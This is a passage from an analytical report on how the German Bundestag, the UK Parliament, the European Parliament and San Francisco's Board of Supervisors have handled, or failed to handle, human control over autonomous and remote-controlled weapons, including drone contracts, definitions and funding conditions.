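It is less clear what happens when the enemy jams the connection. When Helsing presented the HX-2 in December 2024, it said the drone could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a data link, and that a human would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. The difference between the two matters under jamming, because an operator "in the loop" cannot approve an attack, while one "on the loop" cannot stop it. A drone that loses contact after an operator has marked a tank can follow that tank and still be semi-autonomous. If it loses contact earlier and chooses a tank itself, it is an autonomous weapon.

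Jamming was also one of the main complaints about the HX-2 in Ukraine. IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist research group, collected press reports that Russian interference had cut the link between drones and operators near the front, and that the model sent there lacked AI components meant for flying without a pilot. Another report gave a hit rate of 36 percent, which Helsing denied. The argument about reliability was partly about autonomy, because the obvious way to make a drone work under jamming is to let its software do more of the operator's job. German newspapers treated it as a question of whether the drone worked, and hardly anyone in Berlin presented it as a question of autonomy.

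Both February contracts also contain an "innovation clause" that requires the companies to supply the latest technology. This makes sense for a weapon that could be obsolete in months, but later drones may have different software from those the committee approved, without a price change that would alert it. The committee could have asked for a new vote if an update changed how the drones select targets, as it did for spending above 1 billion euros.

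The government's position has also become more permissive since 2020. That year, the ministry told the Bundestag that people would always decide when an armed drone used its weapons. In September 2026, *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, reported that the government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement, and that Germany is pushing internationally for more freedom to use autonomous weapons. The government could say that it only ever rejected weapons beyond all human control, which would confirm that its earlier promise ruled out little.

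Members of the Bundestag have begun to ask about this. At the request of one of them, the parliament's research service finished the 23-page study *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) on 6 November. It considers when a person's part in a decision to attack amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. Its criteria include whether the operator understands the system, whether the system behaves predictably and whether somebody can intervene in time. One section covers weapons that have lost their data link. The study does not express the Bundestag's official view.

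Two journalists interpreted the study very differently. In *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, Monroy (2026) wrote that it cast doubt on whether the army could use its new drones lawfully. In *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, Wiegold (2026) wrote that the study was about autonomous weapons in general and that the German drones looked comparatively unproblematic by its standards. Wiegold is right that the study does not assess the two drone models. His conclusion about them seems sound when an operator has confirmed the target, but less so when a drone keeps searching after the connection fails.

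The study would have been more useful nine months earlier. By the time it became public on 24 November, the German brigade in Lithuania was already testing about 100 of the drones at a training area 20 kilometres from Belarus.

### Whether Germany had already had the debate

| | Missiles for the Heron TP | Loitering munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Eight years from the first hearing | About four months from the October 2025 trials |
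| Public hearings | Defence committee in 2014, ministry events in 2020 | None known before the February vote |
| Main subjects | Targeted killing, protection of soldiers, law and ethics | Cost, reliability, Peter Thiel |
| First purchase | 140 missiles | About 6,500 drones, plus Rheinmetall's |
| Who picks the target | Officers and crew | Software proposes, an operator approves |
| Known conditions | Bundestag resolution for each mission area, crews in the area, no targeted killings | Spending cap, reports, qualification tests |

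IMI complained just before the vote that there was hardly any political debate left about what it called an epochal break in weapons. It noted that rules for ethical use, prominent in 2020, were no longer being discussed, and that the public was arguing about whether the drones worked. IMI opposes German rearmament in general, so it would probably have objected to the purchase however much it was debated. But its description of the discussion fits the reported conditions and the coverage in the trade press, which did not object to the purchase.

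Supporters of the contracts can answer that Germany had already spent eight years debating the ethics of armed drones and did not need to start again. The threat had also changed. The Heron TP was meant for missions such as those in Afghanistan and Mali, which Germany could choose to join or leave. The brigade in Lithuania is meant to deter a Russian attack, and soldiers in Ukraine had shown how important cheap attack drones were. Schwarz told Defense News that Germany had to adjust to the world as it was. Another eight years of debate could have left the brigade facing Russian drones without comparable drones of its own.

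The changed threat is a good reason to buy the drones and to decide quickly. It is a weaker reason to leave out a condition on autonomy, because Russian jamming makes drones that choose their own targets attractive. A war in Lithuania would also be fought among an ally's civilians, so the law on distinguishing them from soldiers would matter at least as much as in Mali. Adding a condition on autonomy would not have taken years. The committee wrote a spending cap into the contracts within days or weeks, and could also have barred the drones from selecting targets without an operator until the Bundestag had agreed.

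The claim that the ethical question was settled is only partly true. Germans who accepted the 2022 decision accepted that a pilot may kill by remote control under strict rules. The ministry had won that argument largely by stressing that a pilot would always be in charge, so it could hardly treat the same debate as approval for software that finds the targets. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, a legal analysis published that November, still described the basic questions about AI in weapons as unresolved. A better argument for the government is that the drones approved in February raised no new question because they leave the final choice to an operator. That may well be right for the versions now in testing, but as far as anyone knows, the committee has not required that an operator make the final choice.

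Some of the difference between the two episodes comes from party politics. In 2020 the SPD was a reluctant partner in government and could stop the missiles. In 2026 it held the defence ministry, its budget specialist supported the drones, and its coalition partner, the CDU/CSU, had wanted armed drones for years. Most of the opposition was willing to accept the contracts, and the parties that could have stopped them did not disagree about autonomy. It was also easier to explain to voters that an American billionaire had a stake in the manufacturer than to explain the difference between proposing a target and selecting one.

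The mission vote is also a weaker safeguard for the loitering munitions. In 2022 the two committees could require the Bundestag to authorise armed Heron TPs separately for each mission area, because they expected the drones to fly on missions that needed a mandate. The loitering munitions will go to a brigade already in Lithuania. If Russia attacked, the government could order the brigade to fight and seek the Bundestag's consent afterwards, as the law allows when danger is imminent. Members would have little time to discuss how the drones select targets, and hardly any would vote against defending the brigade because of concerns about targeting.

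The purchasing vote may not last in its present form. *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026) reports that in September Thomas Röwekamp, the CDU chairman of the defence committee, proposed abolishing the 25-million-euro submissions and involving parliament earlier in procurement. Earlier involvement could help with autonomy, because the ministry decides long before signing a contract what a drone's software should do. But the proposal would end the vote that let the Bundestag cap the drone contracts, and the ministry could ignore a committee that only discusses plans. Under the current rule, the ministry must return to the committee if it wants to spend more than a billion euros with any of the three companies, and members could then make human selection of targets a condition of approval.

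## The United Kingdom: a parliamentary inquiry without a power to decide

British members of parliament have no vote like the one Germany's budget committee used to cap drone contracts. The House of Commons approves defence spending in a few very large sums, and the Ministry of Defence decides which weapons to buy. Governments usually ask the Commons before taking military action, as the prime minister did over Syria in 2013, a convention that Army Technology dates to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, a vote to approve military action does not determine how much autonomy the weapons may have.

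Parliament could pass a law limiting autonomous weapons, though the government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable. In November 2021, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would only have required the government to review what AI in weapons meant for British forces. He withdrew it, and the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and campaigners, according to UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*. UNA-UK is a campaigning charity that helps to run the British arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

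Parliament also does not see the government's legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. British officials carry out these reviews themselves and do not normally publish the results.

### A year of evidence

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee to spend a year studying AI in weapon systems. The Lords is the unelected chamber, which cannot refuse the government money and can usually only delay a law that the Commons wants.

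The chairman, Lord Lisvane, had once been clerk of the Commons Defence Committee. The other members included Browne, the Bishop of Coventry, Lord Houghton (a former head of the armed forces) and Lord Hamilton (a former Conservative defence minister). Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that all of them came from the political and security establishment. That is mostly fair, but Browne and Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had suggested the inquiry, had both called for a treaty on autonomous weapons before it began.

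The committee took evidence until November and visited Cambridge and Scotland, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described a training exercise between two navy pilots. One pilot selected a dummy missile and fired, but the tube was blocked, so a simple automatic system on the aircraft switched to another tube and launched a live missile. Her account shows that automation can go wrong even without AI, because the machine has no information about whether the fight is real.

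In September the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement. Browne asked when Britain would resume publishing the outcomes of its Article 36 reviews. Cartlidge replied that publication was subject to national security. The bishop asked how long a review took, and the committee's transcript shows that neither Cartlidge nor his officials had a figure. A general added that the ministry was considering how to check a weapon that kept learning after deployment, but was "probably not there yet".

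The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, with 36 conclusions and recommendations. It wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and a swift international agreement to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary for the public, also called for "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons, which members thought required better public understanding, public confidence and a larger role for Parliament. The committee asked ministers to give Parliament more time and information but left the decisions with ministers, and none of the 36 points asked for a parliamentary vote on any weapon.

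### A definition that left out existing weapons

Much of the argument between the committee and the ministry was about how to define an autonomous system. For years the ministry had used a strict definition, under which such a system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, compared this with the American definition in his written evidence to the committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. The American definition requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets after activation. He concluded that the British wording seemed to cover only some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future.

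The Harpy, the Israeli drone that attacks radars, arguably meets the American definition but fell outside the British one because it does not understand a commander's intent. Enemark noted that it apparently cannot always call off an attack if people come close to the radar. Under the British definition, the ministry could assure Parliament that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons and still be free to buy something like the Harpy.

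By the time of the inquiry, the ministry had no working definition. Enemark told the committee that this made Britain "a bit of an international outlier", although he thought it was moving towards the American wording in papers it had submitted to the United Nations with its allies. Ministers relied on the word "fully". Cartlidge said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. He argued that the Navy's Phalanx gun did not count because a commander has to switch it on, and that it would be fully autonomous only if it "could just choose to come on and engage".

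If that test is taken literally, almost any system would pass it, including a drone that hunted for soldiers on its own for a whole day, provided that somebody had launched it. Lord Fairfax tried to find the limit by asking about a swarm of defensive drones that a person releases but that then choose for themselves how to fight an incoming swarm. Cartlidge answered that this was arguably lawful as long as the drones kept to tight parameters and were not fully autonomous. Fairfax pointed out that the drones in his example were fully autonomous. Paul Lincoln, a senior official, then referred him to the system's "whole life cycle", but the committee never learned whether such drones would be acceptable.

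The committee's proposed definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon was close to the American one, except that it specified lethal force. Weapons with some autonomy in functions such as identifying or attacking targets would be "partially" autonomous. Phalanx in automatic mode might well count as fully autonomous, though the ministry could say that shooting down a missile is not lethal force. If ministers had adopted the definition and it covered Phalanx, they would have had to withdraw their assurance or explain why some fully autonomous weapons are acceptable. Such an explanation would have given Parliament something specific to debate. Palantir, an American company that sells software to armed forces, also recommended a definition like the American one, so the request did not come only from critics of the weapons.

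### The government's answers

The ministry replied in February 2024 in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024).

| The committee wanted | The government's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An operational definition | It did not intend to adopt one | Refused |
| A swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons | Existing law was effective; talks should continue in the UN's expert group | Refused |
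| Leadership towards a ban on AI in nuclear command and communications | Humans would keep political control of the weapons | Refused in substance |
| Human control throughout a weapon's life | Agreed, with the degree depending on context | Accepted on the ministry's terms |
| Openness about the ministry's AI ethics panel | It would publish minutes, membership and terms of reference | Largely accepted |
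| Yearly figures for military AI spending | AI was too hard to separate from larger programmes | Deflected |
| Proof to Parliament that legal reviews work | A description of the process | Deflected |
| Time and information for Parliament | Accountability was of "paramount importance" | Deflected |
| Engagement with the public | Existing events and expert panels | Deflected |

The ministry accepted the recommendations it could carry out without giving outsiders a standard to judge it by. For example, it agreed that a software update might require a new legal review if it materially changed the weapon, but it did not set the thresholds the committee had asked for. Officials would decide which changes were material, and they would not tell Parliament what they decided.

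The Lords debated the report in April 2024. According to Hansard (2024), the official record, Lisvane gave the government's response "two cheers" and said that ministers had made no apparent effort to show how they would be accountable to Parliament. Peers did not vote on any recommendation because the motion was only to "take note" of the report. The committee was also less united than its report suggested. Hamilton told the House that he did not look to international law for an answer, although he had signed the report, which called for a new agreement. Houghton, who declared that he advised three companies with an interest in military AI, urged the government not to let undue caution inhibit progress.

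### Why ministers wanted to keep the decision

The ministry objected to a definition mainly because it thought campaigners would use one as the starting point for a ban. A definition describes what a weapon could do, but the ministry wanted to judge a weapon together with the controls on its use. It feared that a ban would cover a system that could act autonomously even if its operators never let it. It also argued that Russia and other adversaries would ignore any treaty. The defence minister in the Lords, the Earl of Minto, called a swift international agreement "a gift to our adversaries".

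This is a reasonable argument against a bad treaty, but a weaker one against a domestic definition. The United States has had a definition of autonomous weapons since 2012 and has not banned them. Parliament could likewise have used a definition to find out which weapons the ministry was buying, without forbidding any.

Ministers also argued that the law of war already covers every weapon, whatever its technology, and has wide international support. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a pilot or a program chooses the target. But the law does not specify how long a drone may search without an operator. Members of parliament also cannot check the ministry's view that a weapon is lawful when they do not see the reviews.

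Speed was another concern. Lincoln told the committee that the ministry used to take about 240 days to sign a contract, and that a new process for software had cut this to an average of 120. A parliamentary vote on every purchase would add to the delay. A vote only on weapons whose software selects targets would delay far fewer purchases, and the German vote on attack drones shows that parliamentary approval can be quick.

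The ministry promised to share suitable information about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms", but named none. It had given the Lords committee private briefings during the inquiry, which suggests that secrecy need not prevent scrutiny. Parliament already has a committee that sees classified material about the intelligence agencies, and ministers could have offered a similar arrangement for weapons.

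Clement-Jones asked Cartlidge how he knew that the public supported his policy. Cartlidge said that elections settle such matters, and that voters expect a government to act in the national interest when something new comes up. Lisvane objected that an election result does not authorise every policy that follows, and that examining those policies is Parliament's job. Lisvane's view fits the polling evidence better, since few voters follow the subject closely enough to base their vote on it. The ministry acknowledged that it does not usually consult or poll the public, whereas the German defence ministry held a series of public events before asking to arm the Heron TP.

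### Policy before and after the inquiry

Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the response merely confirmed a course already decided on. They were right about human control. The ministry had told peers in 2022 that it opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", and it restated this position when it accepted the committee's recommendation. For applying its AI principles, the ministry was also already drafting the detailed rules that it later issued as Joint Service Publication 936. Lincoln had described that work to the committee three months before the committee reported.

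The ministry's position on adopting a definition may even have hardened. In September 2023 Lincoln thought that having one was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too constraining. Five months later the ministry treated the idea as a threat to British defence interests.

The inquiry had more effect on what outsiders can find out. By the time of the April debate, the ministry had published the minutes of all six meetings of its ethics panel, though the panel only advises. Minto also gave peers some of the spending figures that the ministry had said were difficult to produce: £115 million on AI research over three years, and probably about £400 million on other work involving AI. Cartlidge's answers about Phalanx put on record how little the phrase "fully autonomous" rules out. These disclosures are useful to anyone who wants to challenge the policy, but they did not oblige the ministry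 to change any weapon or rule.

### The Commons takes up AI, but not autonomy

The Commons Defence Committee, whose members are elected, published its own report on military AI in January 2025. Emma Lewell-Buck, the Labour member who led the work, told the House that it did not focus on ethical questions because the Lords had already dealt with them (Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025)). She said the ministry "must move fast to avoid falling behind", according to Wired-Gov's *Defence Committee* (2025). Leaving ethics to the Lords made sense only if the government had settled the questions the Lords raised, but it had refused or deflected most of them.

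A change of government made little difference. In the 2024 debate Labour's spokeswoman, Baroness Anderson, had argued that the lack of an agreed definition made it harder to talk to allies and industry, and had suggested a framework instead. Labour won the election that July, and its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 planned "dynamic networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" and warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to keep to common ethical standards. Without a definition, members could not tell whether the autonomous systems would include weapons that choose their own targets.

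On 30 June 2025 a Labour backbencher asked in the Commons whether the regulations on autonomous weapons were adequate, and what the government was doing to prevent harm. According to Hansard, the armed forces minister Luke Pollard replied that Britain would always comply with international humanitarian law and was taking part in international talks. He mentioned no new rule, and the exchange ended after two questions. UNA-UK reported that at a meeting in Westminster that year, an analyst from a defence think tank noted criticism that the protection of civilians gets too little attention in Joint Service Publication 936.

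Peers were still raising the subject in June 2026. During a debate on AI and society, the Conservative Baroness Helic compared autonomous weapons to the arrival of nuclear arms and pressed the government on international controls, according to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026). The Lords committee could not follow up its recommendations because the House had created it for a single inquiry and it no longer existed. The Commons Defence Committee is permanent and can call ministers back year after year. It could start by asking which British weapons meet the American definition. Ministers could answer this without adopting that definition.

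## The European Parliament's condition on defence research money

In 2021 the European Parliament helped to write a binding law that bars the European Union from funding the development of certain autonomous weapons. It did so even though, like the House of Lords, it commands no army and approves no weapons contracts.

### How Parliament gained a say

EU governments decide most foreign and defence policy themselves and only consult Parliament on it. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the European Defence Fund, which would pay companies and research institutes from several countries to develop military equipment together. Because the fund's official purpose was to strengthen the defence industry, it counted as industrial and research policy rather than defence policy. Laws in those fields need the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which represents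 the national governments. Governments that wanted the fund therefore had to negotiate its conditions with Parliament.

Members of the European Parliament had already called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2014, by 534 votes to 49, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). On 12 September 2018 they asked EU governments to agree on a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over weapons. They did so in the *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Six political groups had proposed it, including the conservatives, the socialists and a Eurosceptic group.

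The resolution had no legal force. It was also easy to support, because it stated that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons (Parltrack, 2018). But it mentioned the planned fund, and the Greens, who had initiated the resolution, wanted to keep the fund's money out of such weapons. They stated this aim in a press release the day before the vote, *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (Greens/EFA, 2018).

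### From the resolution to the regulation

*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) traces how the wording changed. Turek, a data protection lawyer at the Parliament, wrote it in a personal capacity for Article 36, a group that works to reduce harm from weapons. The Commission's proposal mentioned autonomy only in its preamble, which made funding for weapons designed for lethal strikes without any human control depend on developments in international law. Since no treaty specifically banned such weapons, this excluded very little.

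Parliament moved the subject into the binding part of the law. Its first amendment excluded any lethal autonomous weapon if people lacked meaningful control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". Negotiations with the governments narrowed this exclusion in four ways. The new wording covered only weapons without "the possibility" of such control, and only "when carrying out strikes against humans". It also dropped the word "individual" and added an exception for defensive systems.

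The fund was much more controversial than the resolution. Parliament approved it at first reading by 328 votes to 231, with 19 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027*. The Greens claimed credit for the exclusion but opposed the fund, which they saw as a subsidy for arms companies. All 27 governments voted for the final regulation in 2021.

### What Article 10(6) excludes

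The exclusion is in Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021). It clearly covers a drone that searches for soldiers with a thermal camera and attacks them without giving an operator any means to intervene. If the manufacturer adds a radio link through which an operator can approve each attack, control is possible, even if an army later chooses not to use the link. Funders can hardly know during development how every buyer will use a weapon, so it makes some sense for them to judge the design. But the article does not specify what the drone must do when an enemy jams the link and makes control impossible.

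The article also leaves unclear what counts as a strike against humans. A drone that attacks only unoccupied radars or parked aircraft seems to fall outside the exclusion, however little control its operator has. A tank is harder to classify because it is an object with people inside. Turek connects the phrase with concerns about weapons whose sensors look for people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit. If the phrase covers only those weapons, the EU could fund a drone that finds and attacks rocket launchers on its own, even though the attack would probably kill their crews. The article excludes far more if the phrase covers any attack likely to kill people.

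The regulation defines 24 terms, but not "lethal autonomous weapons" or "meaningful human control". The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) criticises EU texts adopted since July 2023 for also leaving lethal autonomous weapons undefined.

The exception allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". A gun that shoots down missiles hardly needs this exception, because it does not strike humans. The exception matters more for a defensive weapon that could hit people, such as an automatic gun guarding the edge of a base. Unlike the exemption for supervised defensive weapons in Directive 3000.09, the European exception is not limited to weapons that fire at objects. A company could therefore argue that its sentry gun was a countermeasure, though the Commission might disagree.

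Article 10(6) separately excludes weapons that international law prohibits. Turek infers that lawmakers thought existing law was not enough, since otherwise they would not have needed a special rule for autonomous weapons. That is plausible, although legislators sometimes repeat a prohibition just to show that they care about it.

### Who applies the condition

Companies applying together for money first assess the ethics of their own project. According to Turek, they must say which of a weapon's functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must explain how people "will maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process.

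The Commission then screens the proposals with the help of independent experts. Proposals that raise serious ethical issues may get a fuller assessment. The Commission must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable, and it can write conditions for a sensitive project into the funding agreement. The screening happens before anyone signs the agreement, so a refusal would come early enough to change the design or keep EU money out of it.

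The list of experts who give the advice is secret, although the regulation requires the ethics procedures to be "as transparent as possible". The experts must include people with recognised expertise in defence ethics, but the Commission looks for candidates in places such as defence ministries, universities and arms companies. National governments check their security credentials.

No project is publicly known to have lost EU money, or changed its design, because of Article 10(6). Turek names none and recommends inviting the fund's officials to explain how they apply the test. The rule may deter companies from submitting projects that would fail, or it may be so narrow that no project anyone wanted to build would fail. The regulation required the Commission to assess the ethics procedures in an evaluation covering the period up to July 2024, which would have been a good place to publish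 the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

Parliament obtained a rule on autonomy but left its application to the Commission and national governments. The Commission adopts yearly programmes that set the research topics, including weapons, and needs the backing of a committee of national representatives for both the programmes and the grants. Parliament receives annual progress reports and can object when the Commission changes the measures of the fund's progress, such as the number of patents or jobs, but it cannot veto the choice of projects. In Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny*, the Greens' defence spokesman, Reinhard Bütikofer, called it "scandalous" that Parliament had refused to supervise the spending and described the exclusion of killer robots as the "only glimmer of hope".

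### What national governments can still do

The condition does not stop any government from developing an excluded weapon with its own money. The fund has about 9.5 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, roughly a ninth of the value of the contracts sent to Germany's budget committee in 2025 alone. It normally pays no more than 20% of the cost of a prototype, or 55% with every available bonus. For a prototype, at least two countries must also show that they intend to buy the product or use the technology. If the Commission refused such a project, those countries might pay the fund's share themselves.

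A company could also develop a drone with EU money, keep an operator in control throughout the project, and later sell an update that lets the drone choose human targets. The EU does not own the results of a development project. If a national government paid for the update, Article 10(6) would not apply to it. Under the ethics guidelines, applicants should consider risks after deployment, but the fund has no continuing control over the drone's software.

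The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, does not require a person to select a weapon's targets. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, summarises the reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers considered international law a better framework for military AI and lethal force. The Act can still cover software with both civilian and military uses. Parliament, whose approval the Act needed, accepted the exemption.

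### What happened to the wording

Later laws initially copied the condition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2418* (2023) gave countries money to buy weapons together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It repeated the phrase about meaningful human control and strikes against humans but left out the exception for defensive systems. This extended the rule from developing weapons to buying them, although the EU could pay no more than 15 or 20% of a contract's value.

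The European Defence Industry Programme, adopted in 2025, replaced the phrase. Under its final text (Council of the EU, 2025), the programme may fund a lethal autonomous weapon only if the weapon can comply with the law of war and stays within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Großwald's *EDIP* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it on 25 November 2025 by 457 votes to 148, with 33 abstentions.

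| | European Defence Fund (2021) | Joint purchasing law (2023) | Defence Industry Programme (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money for | Research and development | Joint purchases | Joint purchases, higher production and other industrial projects |
| Standard | Possibility of meaningful human control over selection and engagement | The same | Responsible chain of human command and control, and ability to comply with the law of war |
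| Limited to strikes against humans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exception for defensive systems | Yes | No | No |

The 2025 wording is broader in one respect, because it also covers weapons that attack only objects, but it is probably weaker overall. Suppose a commander orders a trained unit to launch a drone that spends an hour looking for soldiers and attacks them without any further human decision. The commander and the unit form a responsible chain of command, as they would in almost any army, so the drone might well qualify for funding if they could use it lawfully.

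In December 2025, lawmakers amended the European Defence Fund to admit Ukraine, among other things, but left the exclusion in Article 10(6) unchanged. The EU therefore has two standards. It could refuse to help develop a weapon because an operator could not control its choice of targets, and then help governments buy the same weapon under the newer programme.

The fund runs until the end of 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a much larger European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034, which would repeal the regulation that contains Article 10(6). EUobserver's *Devil in detail of new EU defence splurge* put the share for defence and security at 131 billion euros, about five times the current amount. In June 2026 the governments had only a partial position on the proposal (Council of the EU, 2026). Whether the new fund will have its own exclusion for autonomous weapons is unconfirmed.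 Without one, the condition would end for new projects just as the money increased. Parliament must also agree to the new fund, so it has the same leverage as in 2018.

### Precedent, symbol or obstacle

Parliament's majorities for limits on military AI have shrunk since 2018. In January 2021 it voted 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, for a report that called for a strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*. The report also dealt with civilian uses of AI, so some members may have opposed it for other reasons.

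In 2026 members discussed human control mainly in relation to government and democracy. On 12 November they voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution saying that AI should not replace human political responsibility. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that they also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. Such an agreement could include weapons, but the resolution set no condition on them. In June members had backed a new defence innovation programme, and the European Parliament's announcement, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026), emphasised fast and low-cost development.

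Turek makes the best case for Article 10(6) as a precedent, describing it as the first binding law above the national level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The regulation includes special rules for autonomous weapons aimed at people and the phrase "meaningful human control". The EU governments that had called such rules unnecessary or unworkable in international talks, or had opposed the phrase, all accepted both. Campaigners for a treaty can fairly ask those governments why a test that works for funding would not also work for the use of weapons.

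The governments can answer that agreeing not to subsidise a weapon from a common budget is a much smaller commitment than promising never to build or use it. A government can support the first and still want to remain free to build or use the weapon itself. The 2025 wording also weakens the precedent, because Parliament and the governments moved away from meaningful human control only four years after adopting it.

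Critics can call the condition symbolic because the fund is small and there is no known case of it refusing money on these grounds. The condition can still influence engineers who want to remain eligible for funding, and it is easier to require a means of human control before a prototype exists than after an army has bought the weapon. But nobody has publicly shown that the condition changed a design.

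Others argue that such conditions harm European defence because Russia does not observe them and European forces need drones that work under jamming. Companies might also take their most advanced projects elsewhere or leave out useful functions because they cannot predict how secret experts will interpret an undefined phrase. According to Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, one of the makers of Germany's new attack drones, argued that autonomous weapons delegate bounded tasks to machines much as commanders delegate them to people. On that view, a special test for autonomy is hard to justify.

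The comparison fits some tasks better than others. A commander who sends a soldier to find a target can expect the soldier to notice when someone surrenders, but a drone may not notice. There is also no public evidence that the condition has delayed a European weapon. The fund has more obvious sources of delay, such as the rule that most projects need at least three organisations from three different countries. Until the Commission publishes how it applies the exclusion, it will be hard to verify either that the exclusion harms European defence or that it restrains autonomous weapons.

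## San Francisco's vote on police robots that could kill

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature of 11 members, voted to let police kill with robots in extreme cases. The vote on police equipment became national news within days, and a week later the board voted to ban the practice.

A police officer drove each robot by remote control and would have decided whether to set off any explosive it carried. Because the robots were not autonomous, the case can't show how a legislature would handle a machine that selects its own targets. Still, a state law required the police to ask elected members, so the members decided in public how the robots could use force, before the police had used them that way.

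### A duty to ask first

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires police and sheriffs to get their elected body's approval for a written policy on "military equipment". The term covers 15 categories, including armoured vehicles, tear gas, assault rifles and "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), the policy must give the quantity, capabilities, cost and authorised uses of each type of equipment, the training officers need and how residents can complain.

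The elected body votes on the policy in open session. Police must post the draft online 30 days before the hearing, according to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*. Members may approve equipment only if they find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect civil rights. Each year after that, police must report how they used the equipment and hold a public meeting, and the elected body must decide whether to renew its approval.

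Police also need approval to put equipment they already own to a new use. San Francisco's police had acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017, mainly to deal with bombs, so a rule that applied only to purchases would not have covered them.

### How a ban became a permission

The policy the department submitted in May 2022 did not mention lethal force by robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the board's rules committee, added a sentence barring robots from using force against any person. Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, reported that the police crossed it out the following week. Their replacement allowed robots as a "deadly force option" when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option. The department persuaded Peskin that lethal force might sometimes be the only choice, so he accepted the change, and his committee agreed unanimously.

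The police had also left all 608 of their semi-automatic assault rifles out of the first draft. They added the rifles when Peskin objected, then removed 375 of them because the chief considered those standard issue, a category the law exempts. Similarly, the Pentagon can keep a drone out of its senior review by classifying it as semi-autonomous.

### The votes

Mission Local published the wording on robots about a week before the full board met. The board debated it for more than two hours. An assistant police chief cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as an example of when officers might need an armed robot, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022).

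The board added two conditions, recorded in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022). Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only the chief or one of two other senior officers could authorise a robot to kill. The first condition relied on the officers' own judgment, but the second made clear who would be accountable for the decision.

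| Date in 2022 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Approve the policy, with lethal robots allowed in extreme cases | 8–3 in favour |
| 6 December | Replace that permission with a ban | 8–3 in favour |
| 6 December | Approve the whole policy with the ban in it | 11–0 |
| 13 December | Final passage | 10–1 |

On 6 December, the board first tried to reverse its decision by voting 6–5 to strike out the text it had added a week earlier. Read literally, that would have removed the new conditions but left the police's original permission in place. Members rescinded the vote and added the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for that day also show why press accounts differ. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) called the vote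 unanimous, which was true of the vote on the amended policy but not of the vote on the ban.

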